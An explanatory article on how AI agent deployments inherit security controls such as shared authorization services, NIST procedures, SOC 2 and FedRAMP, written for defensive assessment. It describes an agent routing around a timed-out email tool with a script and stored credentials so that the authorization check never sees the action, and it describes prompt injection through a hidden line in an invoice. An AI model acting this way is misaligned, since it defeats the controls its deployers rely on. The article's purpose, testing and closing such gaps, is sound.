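# Inherited security controls and shared authorization services in AI agent deployments

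## What it means to rely on another system's security control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by requesting actions from other software, such as reading a database, sending an email or running a script. These requests are called tool calls. An organization that deploys an agent rarely builds all the protection around its tool calls. Much of it comes from a cloud provider, or from a central team in the same company that runs the login system, network restrictions and logs. Some companies also run a shared authorization service, which checks whether a given actor may take a given action on a given resource. Security engineers call such a safeguard a control if someone can describe and assess it. In control inheritance, one party builds, runs, assesses and monitors a control that protects another party's system.

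For example, a finance department might deploy an agent to answer suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices. The agent runs on the company's internal platform and can look up invoices, send email, and run short scripts to add up figures. The platform team operates an authorization service that should check every tool call, and one of its rules lets the agent email only addresses in the supplier directory. Independent assessors have tested the service thoroughly and found no wrong decisions. How much does that establish about the invoice agent?

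An assessment of a shared authorization service establishes that the service answers correctly when it receives a query. The assessors may have finished before the agent existed, and they had no reason to check whether the supplier directory was up to date or whether the agent waits for the service's answer before sending an email. The service can therefore get a perfect score even if the agent can email anybody.

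### Common, system-specific and hybrid controls

The usual terms for dividing up this work come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue that US federal agencies must use. A common control is one that a single party runs and several systems inherit in full. Physical security at a data centre is a simple example, but the catalogue also mentions login checks, network boundaries, audit logs and access controls, so a central authorization service can qualify. The main attraction is lower cost, because one team pays to build and assess a control that many systems use.

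A system-specific control is one that a system's owner must provide for that system. For example, the finance department is responsible for deciding that the invoice agent needs three tools rather than thirty.

A hybrid control has an inherited part and a part that remains the system owner's responsibility. NIST gives the example of a contingency plan, where the organization supplies a template and each owner adapts it. An authorization service for agents will nearly always be hybrid. The platform team runs the software that decides whether to allow each request, but somebody in finance has to set the rule about recipients and keep the directory accurate, and somebody has to route the agent's calls through the check. A control's wording doesn't determine which kind it is, because the same sentence about enforcing access rules can describe a common control in one company and a hybrid control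 in another.

The provider also assesses and monitors the common part of a hybrid control, and the system owner assesses and monitors the rest. So the assessors in the example did nothing wrong by ignoring the finance department's half. NIST warns that common controls can create a single point of failure and that hybrid controls create risk when responsibility for the parts is unclear. Unclear responsibility looks like the more immediate problem with agents, because the platform team can easily assume that finance connected the agent properly while finance assumes that the platform did it automatically.

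NIST's glossary defines *control inheritance* as a situation in which a system "receives protection" from controls, or portions of controls, that others are responsible for. Somebody therefore has to check that the agent actually receives protection from the authorization service, even if a document lists the service among the agent's inherited controls.

NIST's *authorization* entry collects more than a dozen definitions with two quite different meanings. One is an access decision, such as whether a program may read a file. The other is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk of doing so, for which the US government has detailed rules. "Approval to operate" is a clearer name for the official's decision. It can cover common controls as well as whole systems, so an official can "authorize" a service that itself makes access decisions. An official who approves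 the company's platform has not decided whether the invoice agent may send a particular attachment to a particular address. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used "authorize" for granting someone access to information and "certify" for checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete.

### One tool call, from the model to the tool

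*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the point where security must be enforced. It defines a tool call as any request made through a model that causes a system outside the model to read, write, send, compute or otherwise act on information.

Suppose a supplier asks the invoice agent for a copy of an invoice. The model produces structured text that names the email tool and fills in a recipient, a message and an attachment. This text is a proposal, and no email has been sent yet. Surapani and colleagues insist that the model's choice of tool is only ever an input to the access decision.

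The program that hosts the agent picks up the text and forwards the call. On a platform with a working check, the call then reaches a policy enforcement point, the component that stops or passes the action. The enforcement point holds the call and queries the policy decision point, the component that decides whether to allow or deny it. A useful query identifies the agent, the person or department it acts for, the action, the recipient and the attachment. The decision point evaluates the rules that apply. It may need facts that the call does not contain, such as whether the recipient's address is in the supplier directory. NIST's *Glossary* calls the component that supplies those facts the policy information point. The decision point returns its answer to the enforcement point, which either releases the call to the email tool or stops it. If the mail service sends the message, the result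 goes back to the model as text and the model continues. Depending on the design, the enforcement point sits with the agent, at a gateway or at the tool.

Suppose the email tool times out, and the model writes a five-line script that contacts the mail provider directly, using a password stored in the host program's settings. The script tool runs the script, and the email is sent. The decision point receives no query, so it cannot deny the email and its log has no entry for it, even though every rule in the service is correct. The script is a bypass path, a route by which an agent's action takes effect without passing the enforcement point. This can happen without an attack, and an auditor who reads only the decision log will find no sign of the bypass.

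One remedy is to keep the password away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, so a script written by the model would have nothing to log in with.

They also describe a failure in which the call passes a check that is too weak. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. But the system then issues the agent a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates this credential, and would also let the agent send the summary to Bob. Each component worked as designed, but the recipient restriction was lost between the policy and the credential.

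Zhou and Zhang put the requirement that this breaks into a formula. Let P be the approved policy, M(P) the credentials and enforcement rules that implement it, and E(M(P)) all the effects which those credentials and rules allow. Let α be a translation of concrete effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ the set of effects that the policy permits. Then the implementation preserves the policy if

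α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The formula means that the policy must allow everything the implementation lets happen. An implementation that blocks too much loses some useful work but still satisfies the formula, while one that lets even a single email go to Bob violates it. Software can verify this condition if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are in a sufficiently simple formal language, α never understates which resources a call touches, and no side channel bypasses the checks. The last assumption fails for the invoice agent if the script can reach the mail provider.

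### The reference monitor, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Computer scientists worked out most of this half a century ago for a different kind of untrusted program. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some legitimate user might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the solution an expert panel found most promising, a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can make it approve anything. It must always be invoked. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and always runs.

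Anderson argued that the check must always be invoked because, if it has to be suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The report applied this reasoning to the HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself were treated as the checking mechanism, it would fail the other two requirements. It was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

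If the invoice agent's host program can reach the mail provider without going through the check, it is in the same position as the supervisor. It is then part of the security mechanism, even if nobody assessed it as such, and nobody can test it exhaustively because a language model's output determines its next step.

Two smaller points in Anderson's report also apply to agents. Anderson thought that existing machines could support a reasonably secure query system, provided that the people who built it were trusted and that users had only the query functions and could not do general programming. The invoice agent resembles such a system only without its script tool, which lets it do general programming. Anderson was also sceptical about testing by attack, because testers who break in have found a flaw, but if they fail, the state of the system's security is still unknown.

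Saltzer and Schroeder turned the "always invoked" requirement into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It made Saltzer and Schroeder suspicious of systems that save time by reusing earlier authorization decisions. For example, if finance removes a supplier from the directory at noon and the enforcement point is still reusing an "allow" from the morning, the email goes out to an address that the rule now forbids.

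Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an error and shrinks the part of the system that somebody has to audit. A script that adds up invoice totals does not need a network connection. If the platform team removes the connection, the script cannot reach the mail provider, and nobody has to mediate that route. For agents, this may well be the easier way to get complete mediation, because there are fewer routes to mediate. Bypass paths that remain open are hard to notice because people do not try them in normal use, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed about unwanted access paths in general.

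Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles weighs against using shared authorization services at all. They recommended minimizing mechanisms that all users depend on, because such a mechanism has to satisfy every user and a flaw in it can harm them all. NIST described the same risk forty-five years later as a single point of failure. The objection is fair but probably not decisive here, since the alternative is for each department to write its own check for its own agent, and there is little reason to expect a finance department to do this better than a specialist team. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. But because a shared service has to satisfy every agent that uses it, an assessment good enough for the platform's least sensitive agent may not be good enough for one that handles bank details.

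Even complete mediation leaves a gap, known as the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the accident behind the name, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had installed a compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) in a system directory. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to that directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

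The check ran and applied its rule correctly. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. Checking for the file's name inside the compiler would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files too. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would then have needed to supply a token for the billing file, which they would not have had.

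### What agents change

In an ordinary program, an engineer can list the places in the code that send email, confirm that each one goes through the check, and be finished until the code changes. An agent has no such list because it selects operations as it works toward a user's goal, and permission for one route to the goal does not necessarily cover another. Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, either by processing them locally or by sending them to a hosted analysis service. Both routes might produce a good report, but the hosted one discloses the records to another party. A successful result is therefore no evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions, so a reviewer has to start from the effects the agent could produce, not the calls it usually makes.

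Agents also tend to have several tools with the same effect. The email tool and the script tool can both send a file out of the company, and a rule attached to the email tool doesn't stop the script tool from sending it. Adding more tools is easy, largely because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, data and services. The project's blog put downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion a month in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that can take actions rather than only read data. They point out that a new tool, or a new description of an old one, can expand what an agent can do without any change to the agent's code. MCP has an authorization specification, but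 according to Zhou and Zhang it standardizes how the two ends identify themselves and some coarse permissions. A coarse permission to use the mail server doesn't limit who the agent can email, so an MCP connection should not count as evidence that each call is checked.

Prompt injection means planting text in material that an agent's model will process so that the model follows it as an instruction. The news site The Record gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a hiring system to approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions, and recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

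The invoice agent closely resembles Hardy's compiler, but it is easier to exploit and harder to fix. At Tymshare, the person who caused the damage had to run the compiler. An outsider only has to send the agent an invoice, which can include a hidden line asking for every other supplier's invoices. The agent already has the finance department's access rights when it reads that line. Tymshare's engineers could change the compiler to use the right authority for each file, but no equivalent repair exists inside a language model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of these attacks, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Limiting the impact therefore depends largely on controls outside the model, which the deployer has often inherited.

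### Three questions for any inherited control

The authorization service covers the invoice agent if it can distinguish the agent from other software, has rules for the actions the agent can take, and receives the details those rules depend on. A service that receives "send mail" without a recipient cannot apply a rule about recipients, even if it did well in its assessment. Coverage can also lapse when a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. An assessment made before that change does not cover the new behavior.

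**Do the agent's actions pass through the control?** Somebody has to list the ways the agent could produce the effect that the rule covers and try them, because this can't be determined from the decision log or the quality of the rules. For example, a tester could send an email from the script tool, using the host program's own credentials, and see whether it arrives. If it does, the control does not protect the company against that email. If it does not, the test has settled only one question about that route, and Anderson's caution about failed attacks applies to the others. A structural reason, such as the script tool having no network connection, is better evidence than a failed attempt.

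The platform team is responsible for the part of the control it provides. For the invoice agent, the remaining work includes choosing the tools, writing the recipient rule, keeping the supplier directory current, and rerunning the script test whenever someone adds a tool. Most of this work belongs to the finance department, which may not know that unless the platform team has written down who is responsible for what.

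## The US federal rules for inheriting a control, applied to an agent

US government rules specify in unusual detail who is responsible for an inherited control. NIST's catalogue, known as SP 800-53, describes the controls. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), known as SP 800-37, sets out the procedure for selecting them, assessing them and accepting the remaining risk. The White House budget office requires federal agencies to follow this procedure, and other organizations can use it voluntarily. Both documents are older than the current generation of AI agents, so an agency that deploys an agent has to work out how the rules apply to it.

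Suppose an agency's permit office deploys an agent to handle requests for refunds of permit fees. The agent has five tools. It can look up a payment, read the applicant's file, issue a refund, send an email, and run code, which it uses to calculate partial refunds. The agency's central IT office operates an authorization service, a network gateway, and a log store, and many other systems already inherit all three. The permit office wants the agent to refund no more than $200 without a staff member's approval, and to send the money only to the card used for the payment.

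### Two approvals for one control

SP 800-37 has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Inheritance starts during preparation, when the agency decides which controls several systems can share and publishes a list of them. The provider of a shared control then does much the same work as a system owner. For the authorization service, the IT office writes a security plan that describes the inputs, expected behavior and expected outputs. Qualified assessors check whether the service works, and the IT office writes a plan for fixing any unacceptable deficiencies. A senior official, called the authorizing official, then decides whether other systems may inherit the service.

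This approval can carry restrictions. It also states the impact level the service supports, a rating of how much harm a security failure would do. If the assessors and the official considered only moderate-impact systems, the approval gives the permit office little assurance about a refund agent that the office rates as high-impact.

The security plan for the permit office's system can now refer to the service without explaining how it works, because the IT office's plan already explains that. If the control is hybrid, the permit office's plan must specify which parts the IT office provides and which parts the permit office implements.

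Control CA-6 in the catalogue covers the final decision and requires the agency to assign one senior official to the system and one to the common controls that systems can inherit. Before the refund agent starts operating, its own official must accept the use of the common controls it inherits and approve the system to operate. The agency must update these approvals at an interval it sets. So the IT office's approval makes the authorization service available, but the refund agent still needs its own official's approval to operate.

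Two of NIST's rules about this division of work are important for agents. System owners don't have to assess the common controls they inherit, and providers don't have to know the details of the systems that inherit them. It would be wasteful for forty offices to each test the same service, and the IT office can't study every program the offices build. But under these two rules, the IT office can prove that its service works, and the permit office can cite that service correctly, without anyone checking whether the refund tool ever queries it.

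The procedure does give a careful assessor grounds to check the connection to the authorization service. An assessment should determine whether the controls produce the desired outcome for the system, and they clearly don't if a refund tool ignores the service. The permit office can also add its own controls if the common ones are insufficient. In practice, whether assessors check the connection probably depends on how the plan labels the control. The permit office's assessors can skip access enforcement if the plan lists it as a common control, but they have to check the connection if the plan lists the control as hybrid and names the connection among the office's own duties.

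### The building and the boundary

An approval to operate covers everything inside the authorization boundary, including people and processes as well as technology. The boundary marks what the organization agrees to protect under its direct management or within its responsibilities. NIST uses a building to explain how the boundary relates to inheritance. If the agency treats the building as part of the system, the entry controls and other physical protections are inside the boundary, and the system's security plan has to describe them. If the building provides physical protection as a common control, it is outside the boundary, and the plan only refers to that protection.

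The authorization service would normally be outside the refund agent's boundary in the same way. NIST calls such a supporting system an enabling system, and gives login services, network services and monitoring as examples. The enabling system has its own boundary, and its owners manage its risks there. NIST also expects organizations to consider the risks from connections across a boundary, though it puts this in a footnote.

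The building is a good example of inheritance but a poor model for an authorization service. A server is protected by a locked room simply by being in it, which anybody can check by looking inside. A refund is protected by the authorization service only if software holds the refund, queries the service and acts on the answer. That software might be missing from one of the five tools, or might have a bug. The rule that system owners needn't assess common controls therefore makes sense for locked rooms, but when other software has to call a service, the call needs an assessment too.

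The permit office should therefore draw its boundary around the program that hosts the agent, the five tools, the credentials they use, and the code that queries the authorization service. NIST gives agencies a lot of freedom in setting boundaries, but it warns that very large ones make risk management needlessly complex and very small ones multiply the number of systems to manage separately. A boundary around only the model and its instructions would leave out the refund tool and the code tool. Unless another system's plan included those tools, no official would accept the risk of running them.

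### Why the agency cannot outsource the acceptance of risk

Outside companies can carry out every step of the federal procedure except the authorize step. A contractor can build the refund agent, host it and assess its controls, but a federal official has to accept the risk. NIST also prohibits that official from delegating the decision to another official in the agency. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information even when a contractor operates the system.

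There is also a practical reason for this rule. The IT office or a cloud company may know more than the permit office about how often its own service fails. But it doesn't know how much harm a failure would do to the permit office, which depends on how much money the agent can move and how quickly someone would notice. A provider may also have approved its service with much less sensitive uses in mind. Deciding whether to accept the risk requires both kinds of information, and only the deployer is in a position to collect them.

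The agency can use a shorter process for a shared or cloud service, but only if the provider already has an approval to operate from another organization, for example through FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. The agency's official reviews the provider's documents and accepts the risk of using the service in writing, which NIST calls an authorization to use. The official should consider how old the assessment results are, whether the agency will use the service in a different environment, and how sensitive the agency's information is. If the evidence or controls are inadequate, the agency can ask the provider for more or add its own controls.

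An authorization to use doesn't need an expiry date. It remains in effect as long as the agency accepts the risk and the provider's own approval still meets the government's requirements. The agency must therefore ensure that the provider shares its monitoring results and reports significant changes. This is difficult when an agent's model runs in somebody else's cloud, because the provider might not regard a new model version as a significant security change, even though it could use the code tool in ways that the old one never did.

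How much a provider will tell its customers depends partly on their bargaining power. NIST acknowledges that some organizations can write detailed security requirements into a contract, while others buy a standard commercial service and have limited control over it. In both cases, the agency is still responsible for responding to the risk, but it can give the agent less access. For instance, if the permit office can't find out how a hosted service handles the agent's credentials, its official can refuse to approve the refund tool and limit the agent to drafting refunds for staff to issue.

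An official can sign without understanding the risk. The official who approves the refund agent may receive only a summary of the IT office's assessment, which wouldn't show whether the agent queries the service. The requirement to accept the risk is useful mainly because it identifies a person who can demand evidence of those queries before signing.

### What examining, interviewing and testing can show

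NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, describes three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. Examining includes reviewing documents, settings and records, and watching people or equipment at work. Interviewing means discussing the control with the people responsible for it. Testing means operating a mechanism or carrying out an activity under specified conditions, then comparing the actual result with the expected one. Assessors choose how deeply to apply each method and how much of the system to cover.

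Examination is the easiest way to find out what the permit office believes it has inherited. The assessor can read the security plan, check that the IT office's approval is current, and compare the agent's impact level with the level the approval supports. These documents don't prove that the service checks the agent's refunds. The service's decision log is better evidence, because an entry for a refund shows that the service received at least one query about it. But the log omits refunds that bypassed the service. The assessor can look for those by comparing the log with the payment system's records.

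Examining the code and the network settings can produce stronger evidence. If the payment system accepts connections only from the enforcement point, a script in the code tool can't reach it directly, whatever the script contains. The assessor still has to confirm that these settings are in force, since a network diagram in the security plan could be out of date.

Interviews are a quick way to find duties that nobody has taken on. The assessor can ask the IT office and the permit office separately who makes sure that the refund tool queries the authorization service. If each names the other, the assessor has found a serious problem. If both give the same answer, they agree about who has the job, but they may still be wrong about whether the software works.

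Only a test can show what the software does. The tester bypasses the model by sending a $500 refund call directly to the refund tool, using the agent's credentials and no staff approval. If the tool refuses and a matching denial appears in the authorization service's log, the check works for that call. Asking the agent in plain language for a $500 refund is a weaker test. The agent will probably decline, but it might do so because its instructions mention the $200 limit, not because the authorization service blocked the refund.

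Another test is to cut the connection to the authorization service in a test environment and request an ordinary $50 refund. If the refund still goes through, the refund tool might never query the service, might proceed when it gets no answer, or might reuse an earlier decision. The permit office needs to know about any of these. If the refund stops, the tool does depend on the service, at least on this route. The tester then has to repeat both tests from the code tool.

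SP 800-37 encourages agencies to save money by reusing earlier assessment results. This is reasonable for assessing the authorization service's internal accuracy, but the permit office needs new results for the connection.

### What MITRE and NIST have added for AI

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) adapts the federal procedure to systems that contain AI. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, but the paper presents their views, not government policy. They worried that assessors using criteria developed for ordinary software would miss threats specific to AI. They divided an AI system into four elements (its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data) and matched known threats to controls for each one.

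The result is a list of 100 controls in NIST's catalogue that AI potentially affects. An agency should reconsider what each of these controls requires when a system contains AI, even if the system inherits that control. SAFE-AI recommends that agencies review their common controls and adjust them to apply to AI systems. For the IT office, this might mean checking whether its authorization service can distinguish an agent from the employee it acts for.

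Kressel and colleagues also argue that controls on AI services are typically hybrid rather than common, because responsibility for all or part of each control stays with the system that uses the service, whether the service runs on the agency's premises or in the cloud. The agency has to determine which parts it inherits. Their claim is about services that supply AI, such as a hosted model, and the IT office's authorization service is ordinary software. The same reasoning applies to it, though, because the service can't write the refund rules or connect the tools by itself. If the refund agent's plan lists access enforcement as entirely inherited, an assessor should treat this as a likely mistake.

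SAFE-AI is less complete as a guide to agents. It recommends controls on access, least privilege and logging, among others, to counter attackers who destroy or corrupt a model. The permit office needs the same controls for a different purpose, because an undamaged model could also issue the wrong refunds. The paper's interview questions should help assessors find unassigned duties. However, SAFE-AI changes only the prepare, select and assess steps and leaves monitoring to NIST's existing guidance. This omission matters for agents because adding a single tool long after the assessment can change what an agent can do.

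NIST is developing its own additions, called overlays, which adapt the control catalogue to a particular technology. The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) published in January for predictive AI, such as software that predicts equipment failures or screens job applicants. The outline assumes that the organization has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline, the standard set of controls for systems where a failure would do serious but not catastrophic damage. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and said it might revise it.

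The outline relies on inheritance throughout. Its draft text for least privilege assumes that an AI system's access control may be part of an enterprise-wide identity and access service. It makes similar assumptions about configuration management, vulnerability scanning and system monitoring. In some places it adds an enhancement to a control without selecting the control itself, on the assumption that the underlying IT system already has it. This keeps the overlay short by not repeating the catalogue. But if an agency adopts the overlay without checking these assumptions, its AI system could have the enhancements without the control they are meant to extend.

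The January text applies least privilege to non-human identities, including AI agents, and suggests giving automated components their own identities instead of shared ones, but it isn't an agent overlay. NIST plans a separate volume, NISTIR 8605D, for single agents and groups of agents. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, that volume will cover systems that make decisions and take actions with limited human supervision, which describes the refund agent well.

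The agent volume comes last in the planned order. NIST intended to issue the first two drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. When NIST last updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on October 20, 2026, the page still offered the January outline as its newest overlay text and described the agent overlays as proposed use cases. NIST renamed the project that day because a September executive order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has said that organizations won't have to use the overlays, so even a finished agent volume would only be a starting point.

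In late October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, gave more specific advice about agents in ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they include treating each agent as an identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. An agency deploying a refund agent in December 2026 therefore has good general rules and some recent principles, but no official list of which controls to inherit.

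### Five controls for the refund agent

AC-3, access enforcement, requires a system to enforce the approved rules about who may access what. The permit office inherits the software that evaluates the rules, the staff who keep it running, and the protection against tampering. It still has to write the refund rules, make sure each query includes the amount, the original payment and the destination card, and put an enforcement point on every route to the payment system. The IT office's current approval and assessment report are evidence for the inherited part. For the rest, the permit office needs the results of the $500 test and the disconnection test, each run on the refund tool and again from inside the code tool.

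AC-3 is difficult to apply to the code tool, because a rule about the refund tool doesn't cover scripts. The authorization service could check whether the agent may run code at all, but it can't reliably determine what an arbitrary script will do. A more practical approach is to let scripts run and use least privilege and boundary protection to keep them from reaching anything valuable.

The permit office has to do most of the work for least privilege (AC-6) itself. It inherits the agency identity service's functions for creating the agent's account, limiting its permissions and cancelling the account. But the IT office can't know that the agent needs to read payments and issue refunds and never needs to change an applicant's bank details, so the permit office has to decide which permissions each tool needs. The code tool should have no credentials because it doesn't need a login to do arithmetic.

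A common shortcut is to run the agent under an existing account, such as one the permit office's staff application uses. This account would probably have far more permissions than the agent needs, and the agent's refunds would be indistinguishable from a clerk's in the payment system. To show that it hasn't taken this shortcut, the permit office can export the agent account's permissions and identify the task that requires each one. A tester should then log in with the agent's credentials and try something those permissions don't cover, such as changing a bank account number. Biometric Update adds that NIST's new principles call for access that is temporary and revocable as well as minimal, so the tester should also cancel the account and see how soon the refunds stop.

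AU-2, event logging, requires the agency to decide which types of event the system will record and to explain why they are enough to investigate an incident. The permit office inherits the log store and the authorization service's record of its decisions, but it must choose the other events itself. At a minimum, it needs records of the call the model proposed, the authorization decision, what the payment system did, and the text of every script the code tool ran. It also needs an identifier that links these records, so investigators don't have to match them by timestamp.

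The best evidence for this control comes from having a tester pick a refund from last month and try to work out from the logs who requested it, which rule allowed it and where the money went. The tester should then make a harmless direct connection from the code tool and look for a record of it. The agent must also be unable to edit the logs, which is easy to get wrong if the code tool runs on the machine that holds the log files before they go to the central store.

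SC-7, boundary protection, requires an agency to monitor and control communications at a system's external interfaces and at key internal ones. The permit office inherits the network gateway, which can stop a script from sending applicants' files to an outside address. But the gateway controls traffic between the agency and the internet, and a script can connect directly to the payment system inside the agency without crossing it. The inherited control would then do nothing about an unauthorized refund, even if configured correctly.

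The permit office therefore has to isolate the code tool from the internal network as well, or ask the IT office to do it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes federal practices from October 2026 that recommend strict lists of permitted network destinations and sending traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but they advise designing controls to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. For the refund agent, the evidence would be the network rules now in force and tests showing that the code tool cannot connect to an outside address or to the payment system.

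CM-3, configuration change control, requires an agency to decide which kinds of change need review, to consider their security effects before approving them, and to keep records. The permit office can inherit the agency's review board, its ticketing software and the process that installs approved changes, but it has to define what counts as a change to the agent. New code clearly counts. A new tool, an edited tool description, a different model version or a higher refund limit should too, though a review board used to ordinary software might treat some of these as settings or text and approve them with little scrutiny. NIST warns in its outline that minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves, and there is no obvious reason to expect agents to be more stable.

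An assessor can check CM-3 by listing the tools, model version and rules in the running agent, then asking to see the approval for each change since the last assessment. A change without an approval means that somebody bypassed the process. The approvals should also show that the permit office repeated the relevant tests. If somebody adds a sixth tool that can issue account credits, for example, last year's $500 test on the refund tool doesn't cover it.

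None of the five controls is entirely inherited, which fits Kressel and colleagues' view that such controls are typically hybrid. The permit office's share is largest for least privilege and perhaps smallest for change control, much of which a good central process can handle. The five also depend on one another. The permit office can tolerate an authorization service that can't interpret scripts if the code tool has no credentials and no route to the payment system, but careful refund rules protect very little if the tool has both.

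### The commercial counterpart: SOC 2 and the customer's controls

Private companies usually don't have an authorizing official or a federal security plan. When they buy a cloud service, they often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the provider's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, typically several months to a year.

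SOC 2 handles hybrid controls through what accountants call complementary user entity controls. The provider designs its service on the assumption that customers will operate these controls, which are necessary for it to meet its commitments, and describes them in the report. A company selling an authorization service might state that customers must write their own access rules, promptly remove unused accounts, and send every tool call through the enforcement point. The accountant doesn't test whether any customer does these things, so a favorable opinion on the provider's controls can depend on work that the accountant never examined.

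An advantage of this arrangement over an informal agreement between two departments is that the customer receives the provider's assumptions in writing, in the same document as the favorable findings about the provider's own controls. However, the provider writes one list of assumptions for all its customers, and may have written it before any of them used agents. A retailer can't learn from a statement such as "Customers are responsible for managing user access" that its own refund agent needs a separate account, or that the code tool shouldn't have one. The provider may also rely on other companies, such as the cloud company that hosts its servers, and the report can exclude those companies' controls from the examination.

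SOC 2 also has no equivalent of CA-6, so nobody at the customer has to sign a statement accepting the risk before the agent starts work, unless the customer's own rules require it. A customer can easily file the report as proof that the service is secure without assigning any of the listed customer controls. To use the report properly, the customer would have to give each control a named owner, translate it into a concrete duty for the agent, and test that duty the same way as the permit office, starting with a forbidden refund sent from the code tool.

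## What audits found when agencies relied on approved cloud services

Federal agencies have their own shared alternative to SOC 2 for cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The White House budget office created it in 2011 so that many agencies could reuse one security assessment of a cloud service, and the General Services Administration (GSA) now runs it. Auditors have had more than a decade to examine what agencies do after adopting an approved service. Their audits cover cloud systems in general, not agents, but they are good evidence of whether officials do the work that inheritance leaves to them.

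### One assessment for many agencies

A provider that wants FedRAMP approval chooses an impact level, implements the standard controls for that level and has an independent assessor check them. According to the Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023), every federal agency can then consult the assessment file. To keep its approval, the provider must get a new independent assessment each year and report on its security every month. It also keeps a list of known weaknesses, with planned dates for fixing them. An official at each agency must still approve the agency's own system under the federal procedure for inherited controls, and should read these documents before approving it and regularly afterwards.

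The provider also supplies a customer responsibility matrix, a table that lists the customer's duties for each control. For example, a provider might offer two-factor login, but the customer has to switch it on and remove the accounts of people who leave.

The customer's share of responsibility for security depends on the type of cloud service. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) describes the usual division in *DOT's Cloud-Based Systems' Security Weaknesses Hinder Its Transition to a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023). With finished software, such as web-based email, the provider secures the network, the servers, the operating system and much of the application, but shares responsibility for user access and data with the customer. With a platform for building applications, the customer also shares responsibility for the applications it deploys. With rented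 servers, the customer must also maintain the operating system and the software it installs.

The permit office would therefore have a long list of duties under the matrix if it ran its refund agent on rented servers, and a shorter list if it bought a finished agent product. Even with the finished product, the office would still have to decide who may use the agent and which files it may read. The matrix would not mention the $200 refund limit in either case, because the matrix is as general as the list of customer controls in a SOC 2 report.

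FedRAMP is undergoing a reform called 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. The old process relied heavily on written descriptions of controls. Under 20x, providers supply measurements of security outcomes, and automated validation replaces much of the document review, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. FedRAMP finalized the rules in June (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*) and began taking applications under them in August.

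AI companies are among the early users. In early November, FedRAMP announced that the AI search company Perplexity had received the first full certification in Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate level. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* adds that OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot certification in the same class and that nearly 100 products have started the process.

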